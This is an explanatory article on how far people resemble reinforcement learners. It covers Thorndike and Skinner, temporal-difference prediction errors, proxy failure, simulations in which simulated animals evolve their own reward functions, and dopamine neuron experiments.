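# Humans as reinforcement learners: how far people resemble agents that seek and exploit reward

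## What it means to call a person a reinforcement learner

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a signal called reward, which measures how well things are going. Nobody tells the learner which actions are right. It tries some and shifts towards those that brought more reward. Computer scientists have used the method to train programs that play backgammon and chess at master level, and psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe animals and people. Many writers go further and hold that evolution built human beings as reinforcement learners, and that people, like such learners generally, find sources of reward and exploit them. Their usual examples are drugs, sweeteners and sex without offspring.

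Making breakfast shows what the comparison involves. Sutton and Barto, two computer scientists who founded much of the modern field, describe a man named Phil doing so in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). He walks to the cupboard, takes out a box of cereal, and fetches a bowl, a spoon and some milk. He watches the milk as he pours to avoid spilling it. Only eating the cereal feeds him, but he does the earlier steps in the right order and gets quicker at them with practice. Reinforcement learning offers an account of how the eating comes to organise the steps before it.

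A *state* is the learner's situation, as far as the learner can sense it. For example, Phil is hungry and standing in front of a closed cupboard. An *action* is anything he can choose to do there. The *reward signal* is a single number that he receives from moment to moment, high when sweet cereal reaches his tongue and low if the milk is sour. The *reward function* is the rule that determines how much reward each event produces. It can depend on the body's condition, so that the same bowl yields more reward to a hungry man than to a full one. A *policy* is a way of behaving, a mapping from states to actions. The *value* of a state or an action is the learner's estimate of the total reward that will follow from it.

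Reward and value often differ, and reinforcement learners choose by value. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, gives the example of coffee. Drinking it may be worthwhile in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has a high value because it leads to the drinking.

The total is usually discounted. If the rewards on the coming steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the learner tries to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ (gamma), the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the next step, as 0.9 on the step after that and as 0.81 on the third. A learner with γ = 0 considers only the next reward, so it would not grind coffee in order to drink it later.

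In the theory, the cereal that people would ordinarily call a reward is only a cause of reward. Sutton and Barto liken the reward signal to something generated inside an animal's brain, rather than to an object in the world outside. A stimulus that produces this signal innately, as food does, is a *primary reinforcer*. The signal could in principle occur without its usual cause, and producing it directly, with no cereal involved, is called *wireheading*. Nor is reward defined as pleasure. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's account of a public discussion between Sutton and Haas, illustrates the difference with an athlete who endures pain in training for the sake of a later goal. The example is weak, because an athlete who accepts low reward now for high reward later is choosing by value. What plays the part of the reward signal in a person is disputed.

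### The law of effect

The central idea is older than computers. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes with food outside. A cat could open its box by clawing at a string, loop or button. At first, the cats escaped by accident during general scratching and biting. Over repeated trials escape times fell, for example from 300 seconds to 6 or 7.

In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) drew the law of effect from such experiments. When satisfaction accompanies or closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. He defined a satisfying state by behaviour rather than feeling, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. He also thought timing mattered.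 A cat would quickly learn to turn a button that opened the door after one second, but would almost certainly never learn to do so if the door took five hundred seconds to open.

B. F. Skinner turned the law into an experimental method. He put animals in a chamber with a lever or key that delivered food or water according to a fixed rule, and recorded how the rate of pressing depended on the rule. He and his colleagues also taught a pigeon to bowl. After waiting a long time in vain for it to swipe at a wooden ball, they rewarded it for merely looking at the ball, and then only for closer and closer approximations to a swipe. Within minutes the bird was knocking the ball around the box. In 1979 Sutton and Barto, then at the University of Massachusetts, began to treat the same idea as a problem of computation, asking how any system could learn to maximise a signal from its surroundings.

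### Learning from prediction errors

By then psychologists knew that close timing was not enough. Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue reliably predicted an outcome and then presented a second cue together with the first. The rats did not learn about the second cue, although the outcome followed it just as closely. For Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, this effect, known as blocking, established that what drives learning is the violation of a prediction. The influential Rescorla–Wagner model put the point into a formula that worked trial by trial. Sutton and Barto's temporal-difference rule extended it to the moments within a trial:

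prediction error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) rises by α × prediction error

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the value of the state the learner was in, V(next) is the value of the state it has reached, and α (alpha) is a small fraction that sets how fast it learns. The middle term is the new part, because it lets the learner use a later estimate to correct an earlier one without waiting for the final result. Haas borrows an example from Sutton in which a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, then on Tuesday says 60%. The forecaster can already lower Monday's estimate on Tuesday, before knowing whether it rains.

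Suppose a sound comes just before food, and the food yields a reward of 1. Each trial ends with the food, so V(next) is 0. The sound's value starts at 0, and α = 0.1.

| Pairing | Value of the sound before | Prediction error | Value of the sound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.271 | 0.729 | 0.344 |

Each pairing closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n pairings the value is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.65 after ten and 0.995 after fifty. Once the sound fully predicts the food, the food produces no error, so a second cue added at this stage gains no value. If the food then fails to come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1 and the sound's value drops to 0.9.

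Suppose a light now comes one step before the fully trained sound, with γ = 0.9. The light brings no food, but the move from light to sound produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The light's value rises to 0.09 on the first trial and approaches 0.9 with repetition. Value thus spreads backwards from a reward to whatever regularly precedes it, such as from the taste of cereal to the spoon and the cupboard door. Many of the brain cells that release dopamine fire much as the error term predicts, which is a large part of why neuroscientists take the comparison seriously.

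### Habits and plans

A learner can use its experience in two ways. *Model-free* learning stores values, or just a policy, and chooses by looking them up. *Model-based* learning learns what each action leads to and uses this to work out the consequences of each option before choosing. Sutton and Barto explain the difference with a rat in a maze that has two successive left-or-right turns and four goal boxes. Left then left leads to a reward of 0, left then right to 4, right then left to 2, and right then right to 3. After enough practice, both kinds of rat go left and then right. If the rat is then put directly into the best box and finds that the reward there has shrunk to 1, a model-based rat will go right at both turns on its next run, but a model-free rat has to run the maze again, perhaps many times, before its stored values reflect the change.

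Real rats do both. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, took the lever away, let the rats eat pellets freely and then injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea. After three such sessions the injected rats would not touch the pellets. A day later the lever was back but delivered nothing, and these rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although pressing had never led to sickness. They seem to have combined two facts, that the lever gives pellets and that the pellets cause sickness. This interpretation is widely accepted, though some psychologists dispute it. In a follow-up Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed much less once the pellets had become repellent, whereas rats that had made 500 kept pressing as vigorously as ever, because long practice had turned a planned action into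 a habit.

Animals also learn without any reward. In an experiment published in 1929, rats that had wandered through a maze with no food in it seemed to have learned little. Once food appeared in the goal box, they quickly caught up with rats that had found food there from the start. So reward may determine what an animal does but not everything it knows.

### Where the reward function comes from

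An engineer writes a robot's reward function, while those of animals and people are usually attributed to natural selection. Sutton and Barto describe two nested processes. The outer one runs over generations. Animals differ in what rewards them, and the reward functions of those that leave more surviving offspring become common. The inner one runs within a single life, as the animal learns which actions yield reward under the function it was born with.

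The outer process does not use *fitness*, an organism's success in passing on its genes, as the reward, because no animal can observe its own fitness, let alone in time to learn from it. People also can't directly assess the nutritional value of most foods. But they can taste them, and certain tastes went with nutrition often enough to serve as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Sutton and Barto add that such a proxy may do harm in surroundings unlike the ancestral ones.

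Engineers face the same difficulty. The textbook advises rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that is also rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them while losing the game.

Thorndike noted in 1911 that what satisfies an animal is not always what helps its species survive, writing that "Nature's adaptations are too crude." Food when hungry, company when lonely and sleep when tired both satisfy people and help the species survive. But he counted overeating and drunkenness among the most powerful human satisfiers, and he observed that many things of great use to a species do not satisfy its members at all.

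### Three claims and the reward hypothesis

Someone who calls people reinforcement learners may be making any of three claims. The *learning claim* is that reward signals shape what people come to do. The stronger *aim claim* is that people ultimately seek the reward signal itself. The *evolution claim* is that natural selection produced reward signals as stand-ins for fitness.

The learning claim can be true of Phil while the aim claim is false. Suppose he reaches for the sweet cereal because sweetness produced reward when he was a boy. He might still refuse a device that would produce the same signal every morning without breakfast, because he has learned to want breakfast. Adams's overtrained rats are a cruder example, since reward had built their habit of working for pellets and they kept working after the pellets had lost their reward. The learning claim does not depend on the evolution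 claim either. If sweetness rewarded Phil through some accident of chemistry unrelated to selection, he would learn to reach for the same box. And someone could accept that selection made sweetness rewarding while holding that Phil eats what he eats because his doctor gave him a list.

Arguments about exploitation often shift between the learning claim and the aim claim. The learning claim predicts only that a person who comes across a strong source of reward will tend to return to it. The prediction that people who understand how their own reward works will look for a way to produce it directly requires something like the aim claim.

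Sutton formulates the *reward hypothesis*, which Taha dates to 2004, as the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum, over time, of a single number received as reward. Read strictly, the claim is that goals can be *described* in this way, though it is easily mistaken for the aim claim. An observer might describe a mother's care for her child as the maximisation of some number without supposing that she cares about the number.

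The reward hypothesis has limits even as a description. If a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no assignment of one number to each drink can match those preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) therefore sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than simply affirming or rejecting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the field's dogmas.

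### When a proxy fails

Reward functions are one case of a more general arrangement, for which John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) offer a theory in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They begin with an example from Hanoi. In 1902 the city's French officials, who feared plague, paid residents for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent per tail instead. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Before long, people saw tailless rats running through the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents had begun to farm rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

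In the theory, a *regulator* (the colonial government) pursues a *goal* (fewer rats) by rewarding or selecting *agents* (the residents) according to a *proxy* (tails). None of these four parts requires a conscious mind. When the theory is applied to the brain, the regulator is the system that sets priorities among behaviours, the agents are neural representations of stimuli and actions that compete for influence, and the proxy is a signal of reward. The goal can be either the organism's fitness or its wellbeing, and John and colleagues hold that their account works with both. The choice still affects the verdict, since a person can do something that lowers their fitness and raises their wellbeing.

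Regulators use proxies because they have little choice. The officials could not continuously count the rats, and no regulator can foresee every consequence of what it rewards. A regulator must also rank its options, which requires a single scale.

*Proxy failure* occurs when a system keeps producing the proxy but no longer achieves the goal. Pressure towards it arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents, so that whatever produces more of it spreads, and the system is complex enough to contain ways of producing the proxy that bypass the goal. Some of these will usually be easier than producing the proxy by serving the goal, just as breeding a rat is easier than hunting one down, and agents seeking more of the proxy will sooner or later find them. Cunning speeds this up but is not necessary, because random variation followed by selection can have the same result. John and colleagues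 concede that their proposed link between complexity and failure has yet to be rigorously tested.

A proxy under pressure does not always fail. Agents cannot fake some proxies because the causal link to the goal is too direct. Other proxies inflate but stay informative. For example, if every school gives higher marks, the marks may still rank the pupils. A regulator may tolerate some divergence between proxy and goal, and a scheme that goes badly enough wrong may collapse, as the one in Hanoi did. Selection among the regulators themselves also limits divergence. Natural selection limits it in reward functions, since animals whose pursuit of reward leaves them with fewer offspring pass on fewer of their genes. But this takes generations, and a new drug or sweetener can spread within years. John and colleagues name conscious self-control and the constraints of law and society as two quicker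 checks on people.

In reinforcement learning, to "exploit" usually means to repeat what has worked instead of exploring, and every competent learner does it. The comparison with drugs and sweeteners requires a different sense, in which *exploiting a reward source* means obtaining reward in a way that no longer brings what the reward evolved or was designed to track. Phil exploits his reward in the first sense whenever he eats a nourishing breakfast, but in the second sense only if the breakfast is sweet and provides no nourishment.

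Any supposed case of such exploitation, in an animal or a person, raises four questions:

1. What is the reward? The stimulus, the signal it causes and the pleasure a person reports are separate candidates.
2. What set it? Natural selection, an engineer, a company and the person's own past learning can all have a hand in what someone finds rewarding.
3. Did the learner exploit it? A great deal of reward is not enough to show this. The thing that the reward tracked has to be missing.
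4. What held the exploitation back? Few animals or people pursue any one reward without limit, and the limit may lie in the reward function, in other rewards, in foresight or in the rules that other people enforce.

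## Simulated animals that evolve their own rewards

Programmers can run the evolution of simulated animals and inspect every reward function, birth and death, whereas biologists cannot rerun the evolution of a real species to find out what set its rewards.

*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an early world of this kind. Its simulated animals, or agents, move around a grid that contains plants to eat, carnivores, trees to hide in and walls. Each agent inherits two small neural networks, which are adjustable formulas that turn what it senses into an output. The action network picks the next move, and the evaluation network produces a single number for how good the present situation is. Only the action network changes during life. When a move raises the evaluation, the agent becomes more likely to make that move in similar situations, and when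 a move lowers it, less likely. The evaluation thus rates situations, as a value does, and its rise or fall from one step to the next serves as the reward signal. Nobody tells the agents that plants are good or carnivores bad, but an agent whose evaluation rises near carnivores will learn to approach them and is unlikely to leave many offspring.

The original study found that populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others, but it included no statistical tests or code. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials with each type of agent, stopping a trial when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps. Populations with fixed random networks lasted 905 steps on average. Learning without inheritance raised this to 1,015, and learning with inheritance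 raised it to 1,075. Populations with inheritance but no learning lasted only 837 steps, fewer than the 864 for agents that wandered at random. Inheriting an evaluation therefore slightly helped agents that could learn from it. The trials were also so short that selection had little time to improve the agents.

### The best reward function for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, worked out what it means for one reward function to be better than another. Take an agent with a particular way of learning, and a range of environments into which it might be born. Give it a reward function r and let it live in one of them, learning to obtain more reward as it goes. Its life leaves a record h of everything that happened to it. A fitness function F turns this record into a number, such as the amount of food eaten or the number of offspring. The optimal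 reward function is then

r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

where the average runs over the environments and over the accidents of each life. The agent itself maximises reward and never uses F. One candidate for r is the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent exactly when its fitness rises. Since r* is the best of all the candidates, it cannot do worse than the fitness-based reward on average. The experiments tested whether it does better.

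The first world is a six-by-six grid, which barriers with gaps in them divide into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water, and the corners differ from life to life. A meal relieves hunger for one step and adds 1 to fitness. Water adds nothing. However, a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions in lives of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best was this one:

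| Condition of the agent | Reward on each step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent receives 0.04 less reward per step when it is also thirsty, although the fitness function ignores thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty of this kind. The penalty makes drinking improve the agent's reward immediately. Without it, the agent has to discover by trial and error that drinking makes later meals possible, and value spreads back from the meal to the water only gradually.

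The small negative rewards for hunger also encourage the agent to explore. Its value estimates start near zero, so if every hungry step gives a slightly negative reward, untried actions look better than familiar ones. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simplest fitness-based reward, a positive number for eating and zero for everything else, did very badly because it lacked this penalty.

Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties did better than no penalty. Some other reward functions rewarded relief from thirst so strongly that the agents spent much more of their lives free of thirst but ate too rarely. This is proxy failure, with relief from thirst as the proxy and food as the goal. In an evolving population these agents would have few descendants, so selection would tend to remove their reward function.

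The second world contains two boxes, and a closed box normally has food in it. Opening a box exposes the food for one step before it escapes, so the agent has to eat immediately. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. In one version of the experiment, no food appears until halfway through a life of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions for this version penalized a hungry agent by 0.05 on an ordinary step but only 0.01 when a box was half open. Agents with this reward function learned to open boxes before any food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward could not start learning that boxes lead to food until step 10,000. They also tended to wait beside one box for it to close, whereas agents with the best overall reward function ran back and forth and ate from both.

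Someone who watched only the first half of such a life would see an agent working for a reward that brought it no food, and might call that exploitation. But over the whole life, the same reward led to more food. To decide whether an agent is exploiting a reward, we have to know over what period the reward was supposed to be useful.

Real animals also explore without having first learned that exploring leads to food. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues mention hungry rats that, under certain conditions, prefer exploring an unfamiliar space to eating, and rats that cross electrified grids to reach such a space. They infer that selection made exploration rewarding in itself because it helped animals reproduce in the long run. On their view, even sex only predicts evolutionary success, though more closely than childhood play does.

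The same article reports a more extreme result for an agent that searches for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. Each time the agent eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other corridors, but the agent can see a worm only when standing on it. Over 10,000 steps, an agent with the fitness-based reward ate about 1 worm on average. An agent that moved at random ate about 60, and one with the best reward function ate about 409. The best function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the agent had not recently taken in that place.

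The fitness-based agent did so badly because it planned carefully with a faulty model of the world. Its model predicted worms where it had found them before, so it got stuck. Random movement at least took the agent somewhere else, and the reward for novelty made it search the corridors systematically.

### Why limited learners need other rewards

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied one such limitation, the number of steps ahead an agent could plan. They put the agent in the corridor world and let it see the worm. Reaching the worm sometimes took a plan of eight steps. An agent that could not plan at all acted at random, whatever its reward function. An agent that could plan eight or more steps ahead did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating worms. For agents between these extremes, adding a reward for novelty helped a great deal,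 in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

In another world, the agent had a different limitation. It could not tell apart two positions inside a dark room. When rewarded only for eating worms, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted some chance of coming out on the other. The best reward function penalised places where the agent's model had made large errors. With that reward, the agent took the long way round the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 when rewarded only for worms. The best possible route around the room gave 0.0903.

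Sorg and colleagues then moved this reward function, unchanged, to a world where a giant fan blew the agent away from the worm. The agent still got 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 when it was rewarded only for worms. A reward tuned to one world can therefore work in another if the reason for it still holds. In both worlds, the agent had good reason to avoid places it could not predict.

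Sutton and Barto argued that animals need proxies because they can't observe their own fitness. These experiments add a second reason, which is that agents with short lives, poor senses or little foresight usually ended up less fit when the programmers rewarded fitness itself than when they rewarded proxies. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument about people by Samuelson and Swinkels. Someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by simply trying to have as many as possible, but anyone else does better by valuing intermediate things such as eating and sex. The risk is that a person who values sex for itself will go on wanting it when contraception stops it from producing offspring.

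### Rewards shaped only by births and deaths

In the experiments of Singh and Sorg, the researchers scored the reward functions themselves and picked the best. That establishes which functions selection should favour, but not whether an evolving population would find them. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, did away with the scoring. Their agents gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and simply by staying alive. Those with little energy are more likely to die, and those with plenty are more likely to have a child. An agent's reward at each step is

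reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_move × force of movement

The child inherits the two weights, w_food and w_move, with random mutations, but nothing its parent has learned. It starts with a random neural network and has to learn to move and feed by reinforcement learning, using the rewards that its inherited weights define.

The weights started near zero, and the program did not specify that food should be rewarding. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times with different random seeds (the starting numbers that determine its chance events), each time for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. By the end, the food weight was positive in nearly all agents in all five runs, and mostly above 4.

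Because movement uses energy, Kanagawa and Doya expected the movement weight to be negative, which they compare to fatigue. Three runs produced slightly negative weights, but two produced large positive ones. The researchers suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns, which have to start moving before they have ever eaten, even though it makes experienced foragers waste energy. When the food supply kept shifting from corner to corner, the movement weight came out mostly negative in all five runs.

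Large weights alone are weak evidence of selection here. The simulation occasionally makes very large mutations, and in a check without selection, mutation eventually drove the weights to extremes in both directions. Agreement between runs is better evidence. If chance set the sign of a weight, it would be positive in all five runs only once in 32 times. The food weight is positive in all five, but the movement weight in the original world is not.

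Selection also has little effect on rewards that make little difference to survival or reproduction. In a smaller world with plentiful food, agents lived about 19 times as long as in the original, and their weights barely evolved. When Kanagawa and Doya added a poisonous food that cost energy, most runs ended with a *positive* reward for eating it. These agents survived because their reward for normal food was larger. There is no sign that the reward for poison ever tracked anything useful, so although it resembles exploitation, it may just be an error that did too little harm for selection to correct.

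### Fear of predators

An animal that learns only from experience cannot learn to avoid being eaten, because the first lesson kills it. An inborn negative reward for the sight of a predator would solve the problem. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, tested whether one would evolve. They simulated prey and predators together, and gave each agent four inherited weights:

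reward = w_eat × food eaten + 0.01 × w_move × force of movement + 0.1 × w_prey × closeness of nearest prey + 0.1 × w_pred × closeness of nearest predator

Closeness runs from 0, when nothing is in sight, to 1 on contact. A prey agent with a negative w_pred gets a penalty that grows as a predator approaches, which Kanagawa and Doya call fear. One with a positive w_prey is rewarded for being near other prey. As before, newborns inherited the reward weights but learned all their behaviour from scratch. The main experiment had five runs of 10.24 million steps, in which the prey went through 473 to 501 generations and the predators 47 to 59.

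Fear became the dominant pattern among prey in three of the five runs. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong one for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that prey could survive with these rewards because living in groups had made individual escape less necessary.

They looked for support in the family tree of one run, where the prey had split into two lineages after about five million steps. The first lineage mostly had positive weights for both predators and prey, and gathered in larger groups. The second had negative weights for both, lived in smaller groups or alone, and turned away more sharply when a predator came near. The two lineages coexisted for millions of steps, though the second eventually became more numerous. Prey with positive and negative weights for predators also coexisted in the other four runs. At least two reward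 functions were therefore workable in the same physical world with the same predators. How well a reward function works depends partly on the reward functions of the neighbours.

The rewards that evolved changed with the environment. When predators had larger mouths and so caught prey more easily, prey evolved more fear and more reward for company. When food was abundant, fear became less common and most prey evolved a positive reward weight for predators. The result for abundant food is less certain, because frequent extinctions left Kanagawa and Doya with only 5 usable runs out of 13.

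Most populations of large-mouthed predators even evolved a negative reward for eating, which Kanagawa and Doya suggest kept them from exhausting their prey. In one run, the predators had high reward weights for eating and for seeing prey, the prey population collapsed, and the predators died out. The collapse happened because so many predators pursued the reward at once. They were not exploiting it, since each meal supplied the energy that the reward tracked.

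Finally, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls that cost an agent 10 units of energy on contact. In all five runs that did not end in extinction, agents evolved a positive reward weight for seeing a pitfall rather than a fear of it, probably because uneaten food accumulated around the pitfalls, so a pitfall was a sign of food. Many agents died there, but others survived three or four collisions.

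Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting matters for the evolution of fear, but their comparison of predators with pitfalls does not isolate hunting. Pitfalls also stay still, kill less reliably, never grow in number, and have food collecting around them. A test with pitfalls that had no food nearby would be more informative. The result does illustrate how evolution can attach a reward to a dangerous thing because of what is usually near it.

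### What the programmers supplied

Selection in these simulations adjusts the weights of a few reward terms chosen by the researchers. Prey could evolve a fear of predators because the reward function already included a term for it. In the pitfall world, the reward function had no term for lost energy, so falling into a pitfall was not painful in itself. An agent with a general penalty for injury might have learned to avoid the pitfalls without an inborn reaction to the sight of them.

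Kanagawa and Doya's reward weights also stay fixed from birth to death. In real environments, goals change with circumstances. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) tests an algorithm meant to reproduce these changes.

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) point out in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that what counts as fit behaviour for one animal depends on what the others do, and the others are evolving too. Evolved rewards may therefore never settle. Abrantes and colleagues avoid this problem by having the program reward agents for the survival and reproduction of their genes, including the copies that relatives carry. In two simple worlds, this produced agents that survived and reproduced better than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm. This result does not contradict those of Singh and Sorg, since the competing algorithm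 did not evolve reward functions for learners. The method works only in a simulation, where the program can count every gene and deliver the reward from outside.

The simulations support the evolution claim, at least as an account of what selection can do, because births and deaths alone were enough to make food rewarding to learners that began with no such preference. They offer no comparable support for the aim claim. The pursuit of reward is the most important thing the programmers supplied, since they chose learning algorithms that adjust behaviour to increase reward. The agents also could not have tried wireheading, because they can only move, eat, drink or open boxes, and none of those actions gives them access to the reward signal.

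## Dopamine neurons and prediction errors

The strongest evidence that real animals follow a learning rule similar to the one programmers chose for the simulations comes from dopamine neurons. These cells are in the midbrain and, though few, send fibres to many other regions, where they release the chemical dopamine. Since the 1990s many neuroscientists have held that brief changes in the neurons' firing signal the prediction error, the quantity that drives learning in Sutton and Barto's rule.

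### Why learning needs surprise

The idea of an error signal came from psychology, particularly from Kamin's blocking experiments. Rats in these experiments learned little about an added cue when they could already predict the outcome. Rats that had not learned to expect the outcome did learn about the same cue, because the outcome surprised them.

Surprise can also restore learning. Dudhabhate and Costa note that animals do learn about the added cue if the outcome changes when the cue appears, either in amount or in sensory qualities such as taste. The learning rule explains the effect of a change in amount, because more reward than expected gives a positive error. But the error depends only on how much reward arrives, so the rule can't explain why animals learn when the outcome has a new taste that they like exactly as much as the old one.

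### The recordings of 1997

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague brought the learning rule and the brain together in 1997, using recordings from dopamine neurons in macaque monkeys. Suppose a drop of juice yields a reward of 1, a cue comes one step before it, and γ = 0.9. Once the monkey has learned, the cue has a value of 1. The rule then gives these errors:

| Event | Reward, r | γV(next) | V(now) | Prediction error | Firing of most recorded neurons |
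|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Rises |
| Trained cue appears unexpectedly | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Rises |
| Juice arrives after the cue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Does not change |
| Juice fails to arrive after the cue | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Falls |

A neuron that simply responded to juice would fire in the third row as well as the first. Between 55 and 80% of the recorded neurons followed the pattern in the table. Researchers have since found the same pattern in other species and tasks, and with other ways of measuring dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa count it among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. It is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, deep in the forebrain.

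The brain may need only simple machinery to compute prediction errors. Mouse data from the Harvard neuroscientist Naoshige Uchida and his team suggest that two types of neuron are central to the calculation, according to *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, a report from the neuroscience news site The Transmitter.

### Undoing blocking with a laser

Recordings alone cannot show that the bursts cause learning. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) therefore triggered the bursts artificially. They gave rats a light-sensitive protein that let a laser activate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area.

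The rats first learned, over 14 or 15 sessions, that a sound meant sugar water at a port in the wall. For four more days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, and the sugar came as before. Rats normally learn little about the lamp in this setup. In one group, however, the laser activated the dopamine neurons for a second whenever the sugar arrived. Fully predicted sugar would normally have left their firing unchanged. When the researchers presented the lamp alone the next day, these rats spent more time at the port on the first trial than either control group. One control group had received the same stimulation between trials, and the other had received laser light but lacked the protein. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference was in the same direction but fell just short of statistical significance.

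Artificial bursts also slowed the loss of an old association. When the researchers replaced the sugar with water or nothing, the control rats soon responded less to the sound. Rats stimulated when the sugar was due responded more than the controls, and part of the difference lasted into the next day, when the laser stayed off. Other researchers have produced the opposite effect by inhibiting dopamine neurons, which acts like a negative error.

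The stimulation seems to have taught the rats that the lamp meant sugar without making the sugar itself more valuable to them. Steinberg and colleagues checked this with two flavours of sugar water that rats liked equally, stimulating the dopamine neurons while the rats drank one of them. Afterwards the rats still liked the two flavours equally.

*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes an experiment in which monkeys saw one picture before juice plus dopamine stimulation and another before the same juice alone. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys, unlike the rats, came to prefer the first picture. Timing may explain the difference. The picture came before the stimulation and could gain value by predicting it, whereas the rats received the flavour and the stimulation together.

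*Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (2020) reports that dopamine neurons in mice reflected expected value before an outcome and prediction error after it. By altering this activity with a laser, the researchers found that learning depended on the prediction error but not on the earlier signal of expected value.

### Ramps, movements and flavours

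Other findings fit the simple rule less well. In 2013 researchers reported that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as animals approach a reward they fully expect. Under the standard account, an expected reward should produce no error during the approach, so dopamine should not climb.

Defenders of the prediction-error account reply that the climb appears if value rises steeply enough near the goal. If γ = 0.9 and the last position before the reward has a value of 1, the correct values for the two positions before it are 0.9 and 0.81, and each step forward gives an error of zero. If the animal's values are instead 0.81 and 0.656, the first step gives an error of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.656, or about 0.073, and the second gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 = 0.09, so the errors grow as the animal gets closer. But ordinary learning ought to remove errors like these, so defenders also need to explain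 why the animal's sense of distance preserves them. They must also explain why Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found ramps only when the pause between trials was short relative to the trials themselves.

The activity of some dopamine neurons varies with an animal's movements. In mice that had to tell sounds apart, *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) attributed dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum (the larger structure that includes the nucleus accumbens) to an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the animal does and what it was expected to do in that situation. The signal strengthens whatever the animal repeatedly does after a given sound, whether or not that action is rewarded. It could not produce reward-guided learning alone, but it helped to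 consolidate choices that reward prediction errors had already favoured.

Dopamine neurons also respond to a change in a reward's flavour, which may explain why a new taste can undo blocking. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus* (2024) reports that rats' dopamine neurons fired both when extra drops of a reward arrived and when its flavour changed. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) found in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* that the pattern of firing across a small group of neurons contained information about which event the rat had mispredicted, so no single neuron need carry those details. Scans of the human midbrain contained similar information.

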